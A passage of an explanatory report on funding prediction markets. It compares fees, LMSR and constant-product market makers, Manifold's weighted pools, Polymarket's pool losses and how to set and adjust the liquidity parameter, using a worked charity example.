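A fee recovers part of the subsidy from the traders it is meant to attract. In the sample examined by *Who Aggregates Information?*, Polymarket charged traders 1.8% when they accepted a posted offer and nothing when they posted one. Suppose the charity added 1.8% to the cost of every purchase. A share priced at 50 cents would cost 50.9 cents, so an analyst who put the chance at 50.5% would have no reason to buy. At a price of 90 cents, she would have to put the chance above 91.6%, and above 98.2 cents she would have no reason to buy even if she were certain.

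With *b* at $20 and a 1.8% fee, the analyst who thinks the probability is 80% would stop buying at 78.6%. Her fee would be 31 cents, and the charity's expected loss on the question would fall from $3.85 to $3.54. Over 500 questions with one such trade each, the charity would save about $159, but its forecasts would be 1.4 points short of what its analysts believed. A fee does better on busy questions, because revenue grows with every trade while the LMSR's loss depends only on the first and last prices. But traders would have to spend $214 on a question before the fee covered $3.85, and they won't spend that much in a thin market.

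Abernethy and colleagues describe a charge that increases gradually. Prices add up to $1 at first and approach a slightly higher total only after many trades, so the earliest corrections cost almost nothing extra. *Bounded-Loss Private Prediction Markets* (2017) studies markets that add random noise to protect traders' privacy. Other traders could exploit the noise for profit, so these markets also need a fee high enough to remove that profit but low enough that traders can still profit from information.

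Zvi Mowshowitz, who has traded in prediction markets and run them, would abolish nearly all fees before paying any subsidy. In a 2018 essay he argues that people hate paying a fee more than they like receiving the same sum, so a subsidy does not cancel out an equal fee. The one fee he would allow is a charge on people who accept offers that goes entirely to the people who posted them. *Prediction markets and the need for “dumb money”* (2024), a post on a statistics blog, argues that informed traders in an unsubsidised market need enough uninformed money to overcome the exchange's cut. On a question about a bridge, the sponsor may be the only source of that money.

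### Paying whoever is first

Suppose analysts have brought all 500 prices to a calibrated 80% or 20%, and the charity leaves the markets open until the answers are public. The first person to read each announcement can buy the right answer until its price is almost $1. She earns about $4.46 when the favourite wins and $32.19 when it loses, an average of $10.01, and she takes no risk. The analysts expect to earn $3.85 per question between them and can lose $18.33. In total, $5,004 of the subsidy goes to people who trade after the answers are announced, and $1,927 goes to the analysts.

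In his commentary, Hanson accepts that traders earn money for acquiring information before others do, and up to a point sponsors want this. An early researcher takes part of the reward that would otherwise go to the first reader of the news, so traders who expect an announcement have a reason to investigate before it comes. Some reward of this kind is also unavoidable. *ForesightFlow* (2026) cites the argument by the economists Sanford Grossman and Joseph Stiglitz that prices can't be perfectly informative when information is costly to acquire, because if they were, nobody would earn anything by acquiring it.

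The defence works only for news that is still useful when it reaches the price. If the charity must book its ferry by 1 June, a correction on 25 June is worth nothing to it. The charity can close the market on 1 June, which in the example saves the $5,004.

Closing a market is clumsier when it covers many related events that finish at different times. *Market Making with Decreasing Utility for Information* (Dudík, Frongillo and Vaughan, 2014) uses the example of the Winter Olympics, where one event's result becomes public while bets on dozens of others are still live. The paper calls trading on such a result "just-in-time arbitrage". Its market maker switches to a new cost function just before the result is due, which requires knowing in advance when the result will come, but not what it will be. The switch keeps what traders have already revealed about the chances of the other events under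 each possible result, and in many cases it removes the profit from knowing that result alone. Traders can still earn as much as before for other information, and the worst-case loss does not rise. A second version gradually lowers the reward for information that loses value over time, such as an unemployment rate that becomes less useful to a government as the year runs out.

Neither method deals with an unexpected press release. The charity could ask its own staff to enter public news. Their winnings would cost it nothing, since they would be trading on its behalf against its own market maker, but somebody would have to watch 500 topics. Traders who race to enter the news do that work, though the charity may be overpaying them. *Evidence Markets* (2026) proposes a variant of the LMSR in which traders submit evidence along with their probabilities. This would at least let a sponsor see whether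 a trade was based on research or on a headline.

The subsidy also benefits people who never trade. The LessWrong post points out that the sponsor pays for information that a public price gives to everyone, so sponsors will tend to pay for too little of it. An organisation that keeps its prices private avoids this problem.

### Other uses for the same money

Before subsidizing liquidity, Mowshowitz would put effort into writing rules that cover every odd case, which he considers the cheapest subsidy. Next he would pay winners quickly and compensate people whose money is tied up in a bet that is later cancelled. One commenter on his essay objects that quick payment matters mainly to sports bettors, who want their money back for the next match, and that getting the answer right matters more on a question lasting six months. The commenter also doubts Mowshowitz's suggestion of paying both sides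 when a result is disputed, because this would encourage people to bet on badly worded questions and then complain.

If a market has no liquidity at all, however, Mowshowitz would provide some at once. He suggests a deliberately "dumb" market maker that follows known rules. It might bid 48% and offer at 53%, with $1,000 available on each side. If somebody bought 40% of the amount offered, it would raise both prices by 40% of the gap between them, to 50% and 55%. The LMSR is similar in spirit. One participant in the discussion called it clever but much too complex to work, but it has worked in practice. Inkling, a company that sells prediction markets, used it to run CNN's political markets in 2008, and more than 55,000 people made close to three million trades in nine months. Ken Kittlitz of Consensus Point, whom Hanson quotes, says that markets with an automated market maker get at least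 ten times as many trades as markets without one. However, his firm sells the software, and more trades don't necessarily mean better forecasts.

A human market maker could lose less than a program by judging which traders are informed. Hanson cites an experiment by Jan Krahnen and Martin Weber in which human market makers combined information as well as an order book did. But spending five minutes a week on each of 500 questions for twenty weeks would take 833 hours and cost $25,000 at $30 an hour, while the program's worst-case loss is $6,931. Mowshowitz adds that a clever market maker attracts fewer people to a thin market because it is a less obvious target, so he would bring one in only as the market matures. In *A Bayesian Market Maker*, Brahma, Chakraborty and colleagues propose a program that learns from the trades it receives, but Dudík and colleagues note that it has no guaranteed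 limit on its loss.

Exchanges with order books can instead pay people to post offers. On a question with one informed analyst, this means paying an uninformed colleague to lose money to her. If he offers 28 shares at 52 cents and she knows that the chance is 80%, he loses $7.84 on average. The LMSR with *b* at $20 loses an average of $3.85 on about the same number of shares, because it raises the price as she buys. Unless he were paid at least $7.84, he would quote prices so far apart that she could not profit. The successful market makers in *Who Aggregates Information?* seem to quote such prices. They made 91.4% of their profit by holding shares until resolution, mostly shares that other traders had underpriced, and the paper concludes that their quotes keep informed traders out. In its model, informed traders use the LMSR if one is available.

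*What Happens When Institutional Liquidity Enters Prediction Markets* (2026) predicts that professional market makers will bring clearer improvements in the prices at which people can trade than in forecasts. The paper demonstrates its methods on synthetic data, so this is not an empirical finding.

Paying for trades is riskier than paying for offers, because two accounts can trade back and forth to collect the bonus, a practice known as wash trading. Mowshowitz describes an alternative that is hard to abuse, in which the sponsor periodically accepts the best offer on each side of the order book and deliberately pays the gap between them. This gives traders a reason to offer better prices to win the sponsor's business. But it also needs several people who are willing to post offers.

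Paying forecasters directly is the best choice when the sponsor knows whom to ask. One analyst paid by a proper scoring rule costs no more than an LMSR with the same *b*, doesn't have to learn to trade, and reports on a fixed date, so no money goes to people who wait for the announcement. If the charity doesn't know which of its five analysts has called the contractor, it must pay all five, which costs an expected $19.27 per question instead of $3.85 if they all correctly report 80%. It then gets five separately formed opinions instead of the LMSR's single price.

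## Constant-product and other pricing curves

The sponsor of an LMSR chooses how much to risk, but the formula determines how much of that money traders can earn at each price. Other formulas divide the same budget differently. The best known is the constant-product market maker, which holds YES and NO shares and keeps the product of the two holdings fixed. The cryptocurrency exchange Uniswap popularized the rule, and Manifold, a play-money website where anyone can open a prediction market, adapted it for forecasting.

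### A pool of YES and NO shares

A YES share and a NO share are together always worth $1, so a sponsor can turn $100 into 100 of each. Manifold does this in its own currency when a user opens a question with a subsidy of 100. These shares form the pool. If the pool holds *x* YES shares and *y* NO shares, the market maker accepts any trade that leaves *x* × *y* unchanged.

Someone who spends *m* dollars on YES first turns them into *m* YES and *m* NO shares. She keeps the YES shares and gives the NO shares to the pool, which now holds *y* + *m* of them. To keep the product fixed, the pool must hold *xy*/(*y* + *m*) YES shares, and it gives her the rest. In total she receives

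shares = *m* + *x* − *xy*/(*y* + *m*)

On a very small trade, the pool gives *x*/*y* YES shares for each NO share. A dollar then buys YES shares at a rate of 1 + *x*/*y*, which makes the price of one

YES price = *y*/(*x* + *y*)

Suppose the charity puts $69.31 into a pool for its harbour bridge question, the same amount it would risk on an LMSR with *b* at $100. The pool starts with 69.31 shares of each kind and a price of 50 cents. An analyst who believes the chance is 80% buys YES shares until the pool holds four times as many NO shares as YES shares, at 138.63 NO and 34.66 YES. Her trade adds 69.31 NO shares to the pool, so she pays $69.31, and she receives 103.97 YES shares. She gains $34.66 if the bridge opens on time and loses $69.31 if it doesn't.

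If the bridge opens, the charity gets back $34.66 for the YES shares still in the pool and loses half its deposit. Traders could buy more YES shares but could never empty the pool of them, because the product would then be zero. The same holds for NO shares if traders bet the other way, so the charity can't lose more than its deposit. Shabashev (2025), in *Bootstrapping Liquidity in BTC-Denominated Prediction Markets*, gives the example of a $100 pool that traders have reduced to 10 YES shares against 1,000 NO shares, a price of 99%. The sponsor loses $90 if the answer is YES and makes $900 if it is NO.

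### The same budget under two rules

An LMSR also has a pool if one counts each dollar of its cash as a YES share and a NO share. With *b* at $100, both market makers start with $69.31 on the bridge question, but they pay out the money at different prices:

| | Constant product | LMSR |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of moving the price from 50% to 80% | $69.31 | $91.63 |
| Expected profit from that move, if 80% is right | $13.86 | $19.27 |
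| Value left in the pool at 80% | $55.45 | $50.04 |
| Cost of moving the price from 90% to 99% | $481.73 | $230.26 |
| Expected profit from that move, if 99% is right | $11.16 | $7.13 |
| Value left in the pool at 99% | $13.79 | $5.60 |

The LMSR pays more than the constant-product rule for small corrections at prices between about 14% and 86%, so it suits a question whose answer is in doubt at the start, like the one about the bridge. Outside that range the constant-product rule pays more, which makes it better for a question whose price will spend a long time near 0% or 100%, if the difference between 97% and 99% matters. The constant-product rule also leaves more profit for the first person to read the announcement. If the price beforehand is a calibrated 80%, that person can expect to collect up to $55.45 under the constant-product rule and up to $50.04 under the LMSR.

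Shabashev considers the LMSR less practical for a consumer website. He argues that the sponsor has to choose *b*, that pushing a price towards certainty takes a lot of money, and that traders find the link to $1 shares less direct. But a sponsor using the constant-product rule also has to choose the size of the deposit. The second objection counts against the constant-product rule, because moving the price from 50% to 99% costs $620 with it and $391 with an LMSR of the same budget. Both rules sell shares that pay $1, so the constant product's only advantage on these points is that it is easier to explain.

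### Manifold's weighted pool

The plain constant-product rule wastes money on questions that open far from 50%. A sponsor's $100 buys 100 YES and 100 NO shares, but to open a question at 5%, the pool must hold all 100 YES shares and only 5.26 NO shares. The sponsor can keep the other 94.74 NO shares as a bet against the event, but nobody can trade against them. At the opening price, these leftover shares are worth $90 and the pool is worth $10.

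Manifold solves this by giving the two holdings different weights. Its market maker keeps *x*ʷ *y*¹⁻ʷ fixed, where *w* is the weight on YES, and the price becomes

YES price = *wy*/(*wy* + (1 − *w*)*x*)

When the two holdings are equal, the price is *w*. To open at a price of 0.05, a sponsor can therefore set *w* at 0.05 and put all 100 pairs into the pool. According to Manifold's *Guide to Market Types*, the site has used this rule for yes-or-no questions created since 15 March 2022, with the creator's opening probability as the weight. A share now pays a fixed amount, whereas under the previous pari-mutuel system later bets could reduce the payout on an earlier one.

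The weighted rule makes far more of the budget available on unlikely events. If the sponsor risks at most $100 on a question that opens at 5%, a trader who correctly moves the price to 1% expects to earn $4.05 from the weighted pool and 83 cents from an LMSR. If the event doesn't happen, the LMSR can lose at most $1.71, while the weighted pool could lose nearly all of its $100, although traders would need enormous sums to take it. A trader who spent $10,000 on NO shares would make a profit of $21.57 if the event didn't happen.

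A sponsor who adds money after the price has moved faces the leftover-share problem again. The bridge pool at 80% holds 34.66 YES and 138.63 NO shares. If the charity added another 100 of each, the price would fall to 64% without any news. To keep the price at 80% with fixed weights, it could add only 25 YES shares for every 100 NO shares, leaving 75 YES shares worth $60 outside the pool. On yes-or-no questions, Manifold adjusts the weight instead. Raising *w* from 0.5 to about 0.69 would let the charity add all 200 shares and keep the price at 80%.

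Manifold once let people withdraw subsidies they had added to a market. Some users improved their profit records by subsidizing a market, betting in it and then taking the subsidy back, so the site stopped allowing these withdrawals. It now adds each new subsidy to the pool gradually, at random times.

Questions with several possible answers still had the problem in late 2025. Manifold runs a separate yes-or-no pool for each answer, which the LessWrong post *designing prediction markets* recommends over a single pool. But Manifold fixes every weight at 0.5. *Manifold should do anything other than throwing away excess shares* (2025), by the Manifold user Eliza, gives an example with three answers priced at 80%, 10% and 10%. Adding 1,000 units of play money raises the value of the pools by only 377. The site discards the other 623, in the form of 778 YES shares in the favourite, so neither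 the sponsor nor the traders receive them.

She also describes a user who added 5,500 units about half an hour before his market resolved. He lost part of the money as leftover shares. Most of the rest had not yet entered the pools, and on questions with several answers the site deleted whatever was still waiting. Eliza estimates his loss at 3,000 or more. She suggests recording the leftover shares and paying them out at resolution, while one commenter prefers adjustable weights for every kind of question. Until a site adopts one of these changes, a sponsor of a question with several answers should commit the whole subsidy at the start.

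### Why both rules belong to one family

*An Axiomatic Characterization of CFMMs and Equivalence to Prediction Markets* (Frongillo, Papireddygari and Waggoner, 2024) proves that any market maker with a well-behaved cost function can be converted into one that keeps some function of its holdings fixed, and vice versa. The two versions offer exactly the same trades.

The proof again treats a dollar as one share in every outcome. Suppose a trader buys shares for *c* dollars. If she pays with *c* shares of every outcome instead of cash, the cost function rises by *c* for the shares she takes and falls by *c* for the shares she hands over, so its value does not change. A market maker with cost function *C* can therefore operate without cash by accepting any exchange of shares that leaves *C* unchanged.

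To go the other way, take a market maker that keeps *F*(*x*, *y*) fixed, where *F* is increasing and concave. Its cost function *C*(*q*₁, *q*₂) is the amount of cash which, turned into pairs of shares, would let it hand over *q*₁ YES and *q*₂ NO shares and still have the same value of *F* as at the opening. For a constant-product pool that starts with *L* shares of each kind, this means (*C* − *q*₁)(*C* − *q*₂) = *L*². Solving for *C* gives

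*C*(*q*₁, *q*₂) = ½ (*q*₁ + *q*₂ + √(4*L*² + (*q*₁ − *q*₂)²))

With *L* at 69.31, *C* is $69.31 before anyone trades and $138.63 after the analyst buys her 103.97 YES shares. She pays the difference, $69.31, as before.

Chen and Pennock published this formula in 2007 as the cost function of a cautious gambler whose utility is the logarithm of his wealth. Frongillo and colleagues appear to have been the first to notice that it also describes Uniswap, and they thank Manifold, among others, for helping them work this out.

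A constant-product pool is therefore also a proper scoring rule. A forecaster who gave probability *r* to the actual outcome scores −*L*√((1 − *r*)/*r*). This rule was already known in machine learning as the loss function of boosting. As a forecast approaches certainty, the penalty for being wrong grows much faster than under the logarithmic rule, so traders must stake more to move a price to 99%.

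Frongillo and colleagues also start from conditions that are desirable for trading assets, without mentioning forecasts. Traders should be able to exchange any asset for any other, splitting a trade should bring no advantage, repeating a trade should never get a better rate, and no available trade should be plainly worse than another. For a given opening stock, the market makers that meet these conditions are exactly the ones that keep an increasing, concave function of their holdings fixed. A rule designed only for trading therefore also gives people a reason to reveal their beliefs. Designers can turn market makers into scoring rules and scoring rules into market makers. For example, Brier's scoring rule becomes a market maker that fixes the sum of √(*xy*) and (*x* + *y*)/2.

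### Where the pool loses money

The value left in a pool shows how much subsidy a sponsor has yet to spend. *Uniform-Loss Automated Market Making for Prediction Markets* defines the pool value *V*(*p*) as the lowest value of *px* + (1 − *p*)*y* that traders can leave in the pool by trading along its curve when the true probability is *p*. They do best for themselves by leaving it there. The formulas are

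constant product: *V*(*p*) = 2*L*√(*p*(1 − *p*))

LMSR: *V*(*p*) = −*b*(*p* ln *p* + (1 − *p*) ln(1 − *p*))

Both fall to zero at 0% and 100%. If traders eventually learn the answer and have enough money to act on it, the sponsor's expected loss is the whole opening value. The choice of curve only affects when and at what prices the loss occurs.

A small piece of news is equally likely to move the bridge's chance from 50% to 52% or to 48%. If the chance rises, someone buys about eight shares from the LMSR at an average of 51 cents. The shares are then worth 52 cents each, so the pool loses 8 cents. It loses the same amount if the chance falls. The constant-product pool sells fewer shares for the same move and loses 5.5 cents. In general, the expected loss from a small move is half the curvature of *V* at that price times the average squared size of the move. The paper's term for the resulting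 rate of loss is "loss-versus-rebalancing". It is also the rate at which informed traders earn the sponsor's subsidy.

A pool has uniform loss if it loses the same fraction of its current value per unit of time at every price. Whether a curve achieves this depends on how news moves the price, so different questions call for different curves:

| What drives the price | Typical size of a move at price *p* | Curve with uniform loss |
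|---|---|---|
| Independent pieces of evidence, each adding to the log-odds | *p*(1 − *p*) | Constant product |
| A margin of votes or points that wanders at random until a deadline | *n*(*z*) | pm-AMM, with *V*(*p*) = *L n*(*z*) |
| A gene's frequency, which drifts until the gene disappears or takes over | √(*p*(1 − *p*)) | √*x* + √*y* held fixed |

Here *n* is the height of the standard bell curve, and *z* is the point that has a share *p* of the area under the curve to its left. The paper also works out which price movements would make the LMSR uniform, but these don't match any standard model.

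The second curve, from *pm-AMM* (Moallemi and Robinson, 2024), was designed for prediction markets. With a budget of $69.31, it has $48.64 left when the price is 80% and $4.63 at 99%, close to the LMSR's $50.04 and $5.60. If the price depends on a margin that moves randomly, such as the score difference in a game, a constant-product pool loses value, as a share of what remains, nearly three times as fast at 99% as at 50%, compared with about 1.4 times for an LMSR. If a charity already runs an LMSR, switching to the second curve would make its rate of loss only a little more even.

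Uniform loss matters most when outside investors supply the money, because they would otherwise withdraw it at prices where the pool loses fastest, leaving the pool short of funds there. The paper proves that the uniform curve has the smallest worst-case rate of loss relative to the pool's value. It also notes that a sponsor who cares more about certain prices may want to concentrate the subsidy there.

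The charity is one such sponsor. Its ferry costs $4,000 and a late bridge would cost $10,000, so its decision depends on whether the chance of an on-time opening is above or below 60%. It could open the market at 60% and trade four shares per percentage point, but only between 50% and 70%. Traders could then buy at most 40 YES shares at an average of 65 cents, or 40 NO shares at an average of 45 cents. The charity would risk $22, against $88 for an LMSR that is equally deep at 60%. Because the price would stay within that range, it would be a poor forecast for anyone else, but it would be good enough for deciding whether to book the ferry.

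A sponsor can also combine curves. In *A General Theory of Liquidity Provisioning for Prediction Markets*, Bhaskara, Frongillo and Papireddygari (2023) let each provider of money submit a separate cost function and run them side by side. They define liquidity on a yes-or-no question as the number of shares it takes to move the price by a given small amount. At each price, the combined market's liquidity is the sum of the liquidity from each curve. The charity could run its narrow market maker beside a small LMSR so the price can still reach 90%. With three or more outcomes, a single number can't describe the liquidity, because it may be easy to trade the first outcome against the second and hard to trade either against the third.

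### Spreading the loss over time

The same loss can also occur at very different times. When the outcome depends on a margin that fluctuates randomly, late changes matter more because less time remains to reverse them. A pm-AMM pool then loses value at a rate of 1/(2 × remaining time), as a fraction of its current value. On a ten-week question, that rate is 5% a week at the start and 50% a week with one week left. On average, the pool still has half its opening value after three quarters of the time, so half the subsidy goes to trades in the last quarter.

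The sponsor can change this by withdrawing money from the pool as the deadline approaches. For this kind of question, *Uniform-Loss Automated Market Making for Prediction Markets* shows that the pool's size *L* should be proportional to the sponsor's desired spending rate times the square root of the remaining time.

In one of the paper's examples, the sponsor has $100 and wants to lose a quarter of it at a constant rate. She puts $50 into the pool and keeps $50 in reserve. By the deadline, she expects traders to earn $25 from the pool and gets the other $25 back through her withdrawals. A second schedule also loses $25 but starts with the full $100 in the pool, which gives the fastest start her capital allows. She expects to pay out $16.67 by the halfway point, compared with $12.50 under the constant schedule.

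These calculations count withdrawn shares at their market value. When the price is 80%, a pm-AMM or constant-product pool holds more NO shares than YES shares, so a withdrawal gives the sponsor pairs of YES and NO shares, which she can redeem for cash, and extra NO shares, which she can't. She can sell the extra shares, which moves the price in a thin market, or keep them as a bet on NO.

### How well the model fits thin markets

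The theory of uniform loss assumes that prices move continuously and that traders always know the true probability and correct the pool's price at once, without paying fees. It also assumes that the closing date is fixed and that the designer knows how quickly news arrives and how strongly it moves the price at each price level. Finally, it assumes that prices equal probabilities, unaffected by traders' attitudes to risk or the interest they give up.

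Moallemi and Robinson note that basketball fits the model better than soccer, because frequent scoring makes the margin change more steadily. An election or the price of Bitcoin on a given date may fit loosely, but a question on whether an earthquake will strike before a deadline doesn't fit at all. The bridge question is probably closer to the earthquake, because a single announcement can raise the probability from 50% to 80%, and the analyst who reads it may not log in for a week.

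The pool value is still useful in such a market. A fixed pool's opening and closing prices determine its holdings, regardless of the path between them. The sponsor's expected loss up to any date is therefore the opening value minus the average value on that date, even if the price jumps, as long as someone has corrected the price by then. But the results on timing depend on prompt trading. If the sponsor withdraws money during the week before the analyst logs in, the analyst earns less for the same information and may not trade. A sponsor with five analysts would do better to keep the pool at full size until she needs the forecast and then close the market.

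### Why Polymarket moved to an order book

Polymarket ran constant-product pools from 2020 and had moved to an order book by the last quarter of 2022. Singh (2025), in *Market Making Mechanisms and Liquidity Dynamics in Blockchain-Based Prediction Markets*, reconstructed 2,643 of the pools from blockchain records. About 3,000 outside investors had funded these pools in return for trading fees, typically 2% of each trade. Busier pools earned more fees, but the average loss to traders exceeded the average fee income at every level of trading volume. Only 26% of the investors did better than they would have by keeping the shares they had deposited. The investor who earned the most in fees, more than $130,000, lost over $400,000 to traders.

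Investors did not benefit from leaving money in a pool for longer. Some instead added money just before a trade and withdrew it within a minute or two, which earned them a share of the fee with little risk. That money was no longer available when the next trader arrived at a quiet market.

These losses are the most likely reason for the switch. Moallemi and Robinson likewise suggest that cryptocurrency prediction markets use order books because investors in a pool are almost certain to lose nearly everything by resolution. Both explanations come from outside researchers, not the company. Singh finds that supplying liquidity was much more profitable on the order book, but the comparison is uneven because he assumes that people who posted offers there sold any leftover shares at the last trading price, which excludes their losses on shares that became worthless at resolution.

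Polymarket's order book also avoids the delays of trading against a pool on the blockchain, because Polymarket matches orders on its own computers and uses the blockchain only to settle them. It can match a bid of 60 cents for YES with a bid of 40 cents for NO by using the combined dollar to create one share of each.

The losses in Polymarket's pools are a weaker argument against a subsidized market maker, because a sponsor who wants a forecast accepts such losses from the start. Investors in the pools wanted a profit, and fees did not cover what they lost to informed traders. Polymarket's order book needs subsidies too. The exchange pays people to keep offers open, and pays more for large offers, for offers on both sides and for offers close to the midpoint between the best bid and ask. Polymarket kept these rewards as they were when it announced changes to its other payments to market makers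 in late 2026. DeFi Rate's *Polymarket Opens the Pipes* reports that anyone can now attach rewards to any market.

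## Choosing and adjusting the liquidity parameter

A sponsor has to choose *b* before she knows how many people will trade or how much they will stake. Suppose an analyst spends $10 on YES shares in the harbour bridge question when the price is 50%. If *b* is $5, her purchase raises the price to 93%. If *b* is $20, the price rises to 70%, and if *b* is $1,000, it rises to only 50.5%. One small bet makes the forecast look almost certain when *b* is $5, while at $1,000 the forecast would stay near 50% until somebody staked hundreds of dollars.

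When *b* is too small and traders disagree, the price jumps with every trade. Brahma and colleagues give a formula for the size of these swings. With *b* at $20, an order for 20 shares moves a price of 50% up to 73% or down to 27%. The same order moves a price of 80% up to 92% or down to 60%. A reader who averaged 92% and 60% would get 76%, although the market was trading around 80%.

When *b* is too large, the price may not move far enough to attract anyone to take the other side, and the market maker keeps selling to the same people. Hanson makes this point in his commentary and considers too little liquidity a less serious mistake than too much.

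Bayesian Investor's blog post *Automated market makers and liquidity* (2013) describes both mistakes, too much liquidity and too little, from the perspective of a trader in the Good Judgment Project, a forecasting research programme. In the first year, much of the market maker's money went to people who pushed prices away from their opening level in an obvious direction. In the second year, the market maker offered less liquidity, so prices quickly reached a crude consensus, but liquidity was too low after that.

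### Microsoft's rule

Berg and Proebsting (2009), in *Hanson's Automated Market Maker*, choose *b* from the money they expect traders to bring. They estimate the total, *K*, and pick a target price *P* that an outcome should reach if everyone stakes everything on it. If shares pay $1 and the outcome opens at price *p*, the rule is

*b* = *K* / ln((1 − *p*)/(1 − *P*))

In their sales example, four answers each open at $25. They expect 20 active traders with $10,000 each, and want $200,000 spent on one answer to raise its price to $99. Shares pay $100, so the $200,000 gives *K* = 2,000 in units of $100, and *b* is 2,000/ln 75 = 463.2. At the opening prices, a $5,000 purchase raises one answer to $32.67 and lowers the other three to $22.44 each. The market maker can lose at most 100 × 463.2 × ln 4, or about $64,200, roughly a third of the traders' money.

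The rule depends on a good guess about turnout. If every trader who shows up is certain of the same answer and stakes everything on it, the price goes this far:

| Traders who take part | Price they can reach |
|---|---|
| 1 | $39.56 |
| 5 | $74.51 |
| 10 | $91.34 |
| 20 | $99.00 |

If only five people trade, the market can't show more than 75% confidence, even when all five know the answer. Berg and Proebsting admit that turnout is hard to estimate for a new market.

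When setting *b* for one question, a sponsor with many questions should also count only the money that traders will stake on that question. Suppose the charity expects one analyst to stake up to $50 on the bridge question and wants that sum to move the price from 50% to 90%. The rule gives *b* = $31 and a worst-case loss of $21.53.

The rule ignores the cost of finding information. For $30 of research on the bridge question to pay for itself, the charity needed *b* to be at least $156. At that level, moving the price from 50% to 80% costs the analyst $143. If she has only $50, she can move the price to 64% and expects to earn about $20, so she does not do the research. A sponsor who raises *b* to pay for research must therefore also give traders larger balances.

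### Three sources of error

To study how *b* affects accuracy, Dudík, Lahaie and colleagues divide the gap between the market price and the true probability into three parts in *A Decomposition of Forecast Error in Prediction Markets*. Sampling error arises because traders have noisy estimates, so even a perfect average of their beliefs would miss the truth. Market-maker bias is the difference between the price traders would settle on among themselves and the price they settle on when trading with the market maker. Convergence error is the part that remains because the price has not settled yet.

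Their traders dislike risk to a degree that does not depend on their wealth, and they keep the same beliefs whatever the price does. Each has a risk tolerance *T*, in dollars, which acts like a budget. With *T* at $20, a trader who believes 80% would buy about 28 shares at a fixed price of 50 cents. For a yes-or-no LMSR with *N* such traders, the model implies that the price settles where

log-odds of price = (*b* × log-odds of opening price + *T* × sum of traders' log-odds) / (*b* + *NT*)

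The market maker has the same effect on the final price as one more trader with risk tolerance *b* who always believes the opening price is correct. A smaller *b* reduces that trader's weight, but the price also takes longer to settle.

Suppose two analysts take turns on the bridge question. The first believes 80%, the second believes 50%, and each has a *T* of $20. If they could trade only with each other, they would settle at 66.7%. With the market maker, the price moves like this:

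| After | *b* = $1 | *b* = $20 |
|---|---|---|
| The first analyst's first trade | 78.9% | 66.7% |
| The second analyst's first trade | 51.6% | 58.6% |
| The first analyst's tenth trade | 72.0% | 61.4% |
| The second analyst's tenth trade | 60.4% | 61.4% |
| Trading stops | 66.3% | 61.4% |

With *b* at $1, each analyst can move the price almost to her own belief by buying a share or two. She has so little at stake that she is willing to do it again on her next turn, and after twenty trades the price still depends on who traded last. With *b* at $20, the analysts build up larger positions and soon stop trading, but the price ends more than five points below 66.7% because the opening price of 50% still influences it.

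Dudík and colleagues prove that, for small *b*, the bias is proportional to *b* and to the traders' average risk aversion, and inversely proportional to the number of traders. They also prove that each trade shrinks the convergence error by a steady fraction proportional to *b*. In the yes-or-no case, each trade removes about *b*/(*NT*) of the remaining gap.

When *T* is $20 and the average belief is 80%, a market with five traders settles at 76.0% if *b* is $20 and at 66.7% if *b* is $100. With five hundred traders, it settles at 80.0% and 79.8% respectively. The larger market has almost no bias at either setting, but it needs about 350 trades to halve the convergence error when *b* is $20, against about 70 when *b* is $100. It would probably do better with the larger *b*, provided the sponsor can afford to risk $69.31 instead of $13.86. The five-trader market settles within a handful of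 trades when *b* is $20 and would be much less accurate at $100.

The choice of *b* does not affect sampling error, which falls with the square root of the number of traders. Suppose that individual beliefs typically miss a true probability of 80% by one unit of log-odds. About two times in three, the average of five such beliefs lies between 72% and 86%, and the average of five hundred lies between 79% and 81%. For the charity's five analysts, this error is larger than the four-point bias at *b* = $20. The charity would therefore gain little from fine-tuning *b* and could choose a value that fits its budget.

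A sponsor can hold the bias constant as the market grows by raising *b* in proportion to the money traders are willing to spend, as Microsoft's rule does. The best *b* also depends on the number of trades. In simulations with ten traders and five possible outcomes, Dudík and colleagues found that the *b* with the smallest error was larger after 100 trades than after 1,000. A question that will stay open for a year of steady trading can therefore have a lower *b* than one with the same traders that closes in a few days.

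These results assume that traders' errors are independent. If all five analysts read the same mistaken article, their shared error doesn't average out. The model also has traders repeat their bets without learning from the price. Real analysts who noticed a colleague pushing the other way might reconsider, and the price would then settle sooner.

The same paper compares one LMSR covering several outcomes with a separate yes-or-no LMSR for each. When both designs have the same bias, neither needs more than about twice as many trades as the other to reach a given accuracy, but the separate markets put more money at risk. With eight outcomes, their maximum loss is at least $55.45, compared with $41.59 for a single LMSR with *b* at $20.

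According to Dudík and colleagues, designers usually calibrate *b* by simulating a market. They cite a 2013 comparison of automated market makers by Christian Slamka, Bernd Skiera and Martin Spann.

### Where to open the price

The settled price also depends on the opening price, which has one sixth of the total weight in the formula when there are five traders, *b* is $20 and *T* is $20. If the charity opened the bridge question at 30% because only 30% of similar projects finish on time, and the analysts' average belief was 80%, the price would settle at 73.4% instead of 76.0%.

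That shift helps if the analysts have ignored the record of similar projects, but it double-counts the record if they have already allowed for it. An opening price near the obvious answer also saves the sponsor from paying for the easy corrections that Bayesian Investor describes. People may take an opening price as a hint about the answer, and economists have tested Ford's internal markets for this anchoring.

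### Raising *b* while the market is open

A sponsor who can't predict turnout can start with a small *b* and raise it as money arrives. But changing *b* alone would move the price, because the price depends on the number of shares divided by *b*. Suppose the bridge question opened at 50% with *b* at $20, and traders have since raised the price to 80% by buying 27.7 YES shares. If the charity raised *b* to $60 and did nothing else, the price would drop to 61% even though there had been no news.

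Berg and Proebsting prevent this by having the market maker buy shares from itself. At a price of 80%, YES shares must outnumber NO shares by *b* ln 4, which is 83.2 when *b* is $60. The market maker therefore adds 55.5 to its count of outstanding YES shares. Nobody pays for these shares or will collect on them. The price stays at 80%, and future trades move it a third as far in log-odds as before.

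The increase raises the charity's maximum loss from $13.86 to $78.24. It would lose that much if traders learned that the bridge will be late and took the price from 80% to zero. Opening with *b* at $60 would have limited the loss to $41.59. Raising *b* later risks more because the extra liquidity starts at 80%, where traders can win a lot by proving the price wrong. A sponsor who expects to need a higher *b* should therefore raise it early, while the price is still close to where it opened.

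Microsoft was introducing markets of this kind when Berg and Proebsting wrote their paper. They kept changes to the liquidity parameter small and infrequent so that traders would not think the market was changing radically.

A more serious problem, Hanson warns, is that traders can exploit a change in *b* that they see coming. Suppose the bridge question stands at 50% with *b* at $20, and everyone knows that *b* will rise to $200 overnight. In the evening a trader spends $32.19 on 43.9 YES shares, which raises the price to 90%. In the morning the market is deeper, so selling those shares lowers the price only to 88% and brings in $39.09. She has made $6.90 without risk or information, and has left the forecast badly wrong.

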